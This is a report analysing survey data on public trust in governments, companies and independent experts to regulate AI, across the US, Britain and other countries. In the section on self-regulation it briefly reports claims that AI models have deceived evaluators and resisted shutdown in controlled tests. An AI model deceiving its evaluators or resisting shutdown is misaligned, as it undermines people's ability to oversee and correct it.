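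People may favor "independent experts" partly because the phrase is vague. It doesn't specify who would appoint them, who would pay them or whether they could stop a company from doing anything, so people can imagine experts they agree with. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind on AI. People might therefore favor independent experts less once they know the experts' names and employers.

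The format of the question also matters in Britain. NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)?* reports that 58% thought an independent regulator should be responsible for AI. In a later poll for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Support may have grown, but it is also easier to approve of a regulator than to choose it over others to be in charge.

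Americans have no settled view on which level of government should regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring 2026 survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were unsure. But when the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether states should be allowed to regulate AI, half said yes until there is a federal law, 20% said yes with no time limit, and 16% said no. Most people seem to prefer federal rules but want state rules in the meantime.

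Neither political party has won the public's trust on AI. In December 2025, 23% of Americans trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, according to Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*. In October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders likewise reported that few people thought either party had an advantage.

### Confidence in government depends on who is in power

Between 2024 and 2026, Republicans became more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, and Democrats became much less confident. In the Pew surveys, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats.

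Republicans had already become the more trusting party by March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office. In a separate Pew survey that month, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*. It was still early to judge how well the new administration could regulate AI, so people were probably judging the president more than the regulators.

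Democrats' demand for regulation rose even as their confidence in the government fell. In Navigator Research's polls, the share of Democrats who wanted more regulation rose from 63% in December 2025 to 74% in October 2026, while the share of Republicans went from 59% to 61%. Democrats also wanted more from the government than Republicans did, despite having less confidence in it. In Annenberg's spring survey, which began on the same day as Pew's, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead.

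A Democrat who expects nothing useful from the Trump administration may still want Congress to create a regulator, because a law can outlast the president who signs it. Pollsters rarely specify whether they mean the present government or government in general. A survey could separate the two by asking half its sample Pew's existing question and the other half a version about "a federal agency, whichever party is in power". If Democrats were much more confident in the agency, their low confidence in 2026 would have little to do with regulation itself.

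### Why ask a distrusted government for rules?

People may choose whichever side they distrust less. In Aghion and colleagues' model of regulation and distrust, even a corrupt regulator is worth having if companies do enough harm. But Democrats' answers don't fit this explanation well. More of them doubted the government (74%) than doubted the companies (65%), yet in Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 53% of Democrats wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes, about the same as the 52% of Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to prefer government-led standards, by 67% to 61%.

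A better version of this explanation is that people distrust companies specifically as judges of their own products. Pew's question about companies covered developing and using AI. People might trust companies to do that but not to decide whether their products are safe enough to sell.

People may think of independent inspectors rather than politicians when they hear the word "regulation". The popularity of independent experts supports this, as does a Harris poll reported by Ardary, in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In the Fox News poll, only 11% chose the president.

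However, people are willing to give the government considerable power. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported mandatory independent review of the most powerful AI systems, and 81% supported letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) shows a similar gap in strong support, with 53% for review and 45% for blocking. Blocking a release is stricter than requiring a review, so distrust of politicians may explain only part of the gap. Independent experts also can't force a company to do anything unless a government gives them that power.

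The best-supported explanation is that people are describing what the government ought to do, without expecting it to happen. In the May CBS News poll, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Anthropic found that 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it and 19% trusted state and local government. Even if nobody trusted both, at least 32% (71 minus 39) wanted government involvement while trusting neither level. The true share is probably higher, since many people who trust one level presumably trust the other.

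People who say they have little confidence in the government to regulate AI may mean that it regulates too little. In a 2025 survey covering all 50 states, 41% of respondents thought federal regulation of AI wouldn't go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Democrats (45%) were only slightly more likely than Republicans (40%) to think it wouldn't go far enough. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the government's approach was to let AI companies "do whatever they want". Someone with that view would tell Pew that she had no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and tell Annenberg that it had done too little.

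This suggests that many people doubt the government's will more than its ability, a distinction like the one between motive trust and competence trust in companies. It would also explain why they still ask for rules, since public pressure might make an unwilling government act but can't give it the ability to. This fits Bullock and colleagues' regression on the 2023 AIMS data, in which belief in governments' ability to regulate AI seemed to matter more for demand for regulation than trust in governments did. But it remains an inference, because no poll described here asked separately whether the US government could regulate AI effectively if it tried.

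### Confidence in other countries

In a spring 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, 31% of Americans said they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI. The average was 54%. Trust was highest in South-East Asian countries, led by Singapore (81%) and Indonesia (76%), while Germany (49%), Britain (39%) and Japan (32%) were below average.

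The exact American figure depends on the question. In Pew's international survey that spring, 44% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, while 43% trusted the European Union to do so. Across the survey's 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China.

High trust in a government can go with low demand for regulation. In the Ipsos survey, 65% of Indians trusted their government on AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed 47 countries. India had the lowest share of people who thought AI regulation was needed (48%) and the highest share who thought existing rules and safeguards were adequate (73%, compared with 29% in the United States). Indians may see little need for change because they think their government already has AI under control. But India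 is only one country, and its respondents may also be more inclined to agree with any statement they read.

### Should companies regulate themselves?

Few people want to leave AI safety to the companies alone. Voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Support for compulsory review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* reports that over 75% of people in Britain said the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, should oversee AI safety.

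Self-regulation is much more popular when combined with other kinds of regulation. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey that let people endorse several kinds, about three-quarters wanted international laws, and seven in ten wanted industry, government and existing regulators to share the work. Just under two-thirds wanted the industry to govern AI, and about the same share wanted a dedicated AI regulator. Many people therefore seem to accept companies testing their own models if someone else also oversees them.

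One argument for voluntary measures is that a company's engineers know its models better than any official does and can change a test within days of finding a new danger, while a legislature may take years to change a law. Sceptics of early regulation, whose arguments the AI Policy Institute summarises, add that AI is already speeding up drug discovery, giving more people access to legal and medical expertise, and helping small businesses do things that only large firms could do before. They fear that premature rules would sacrifice these benefits and help China get ahead.

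Supporters of regulation reply that AI models have already deceived evaluators and resisted being shut down in controlled tests. Such failures may be manageable now but would be intolerable in models that run critical infrastructure. In *Great public expectations*, Parker (2025) argues that regulation would also help the industry, because the public won't trust AI enough to adopt it widely unless companies have to show that their products are safe before selling them. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which campaigns for such rules.

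The argument from expertise leaves out companies' motives. A company can know more about its models than anyone else and still have a strong financial reason to ignore what it knows, especially when a rival is about to release something better. But designing compulsory tests also takes expertise, and if the best experts all work for the companies, an official test could miss dangers that a company's own staff would have caught.

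The British government has so far sided more with the sceptics than with the public. Labour promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but 18 months after the election it hadn't proposed any. The Ada Lovelace Institute published its poll a day after the technology minister effectively ruled out a general AI law for the foreseeable future (Hersey, 2025, *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*).

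### Suspicion of the rules companies propose

Some AI companies ask for binding rules. Anthropic has proposed compulsory independent safety tests for the most advanced models and government authority to block or recall dangerous ones. But in a Verasight survey, only 9% of Americans thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Another 15% thought both motives mattered equally, and 33% weren't sure. Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, with 53% saying the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

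The wording may have encouraged suspicion, because the self-interested answer described a specific tactic, shaping the rules to favour established companies and block competition. The tactic is realistic, since a large company can afford a safety test that would bankrupt a small one. Verasight's write-up also treats the proposals as attempts to "self-regulate", although a company that asks for government tests is asking for outside regulation.

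In the same survey, 89% supported independent review before release, which is close to what Anthropic has proposed. Suspicion of the industry's motives therefore doesn't seem to have made people reject rules the industry supports, though the question didn't mention that any company was in favour.

Another part of Verasight's survey tested whether a proposal's sponsor affects support for it. Half of the respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund, and half read that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it, a gap about as large as its margin of error. Among Republicans, his name reduced support from 59% to 48%. A pollster could test a safety-testing law the same way, attributing it to Anthropic for half the sample and to independent scientists for the other half. If Anthropic's name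 lowered support, the company's endorsement could make the law harder to pass.

### Does regulation make people trust AI?

People often say that regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. In Britain, 72% of people told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulations would do so, 65% said the same about procedures for appealing against an AI's decision, and 61% about more information on how AI contributed to the decision. These are people's predictions of their own feelings, though, and earlier research found that certificates and seals of approval sometimes reassure people and sometimes have no effect.

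The University of Melbourne and KPMG found a correlation of 0.67 between thinking AI regulation is adequate and trusting AI. This is very strong for a survey, but it is weak evidence that regulation causes trust, because the two measures overlap. One of the four statements used to measure adequacy was that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with AI, and someone who feels comfortable with AI already trusts it to some extent.

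Across the 47 countries, 43% of people thought AI regulation was adequate, but only 17% knew of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. So at least about 26% thought regulation was adequate without knowing of any. Some of them presumably trusted AI first and assumed that somebody must be regulating it.

Support for different measures doesn't show which would raise trust most. In Verasight's survey, 89% of Americans supported making companies publish their safety tests, and the same share supported independent review. The two measures could still affect trust differently, since research in other industries found outside audits more credible than self-reporting. Publishing tests could also reduce trust if the results are bad. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to control AI models may not find either measure reassuring, and might care more about whether a regulator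 can take a dangerous model off the market.

The European Union's AI Act offers a chance to test the effect of enforceable law on trust. The 47-country survey in the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* ran from November 2024 to January 2025, just before the Act's first obligations took effect. At that point, Germans (33%) and French people (32%) were hardly more likely than Americans to think regulation was adequate. If a later survey finds that trust has risen more in the European Union than elsewhere, especially among people who have heard of the Act, that would be much better evidence that regulation raises trust.
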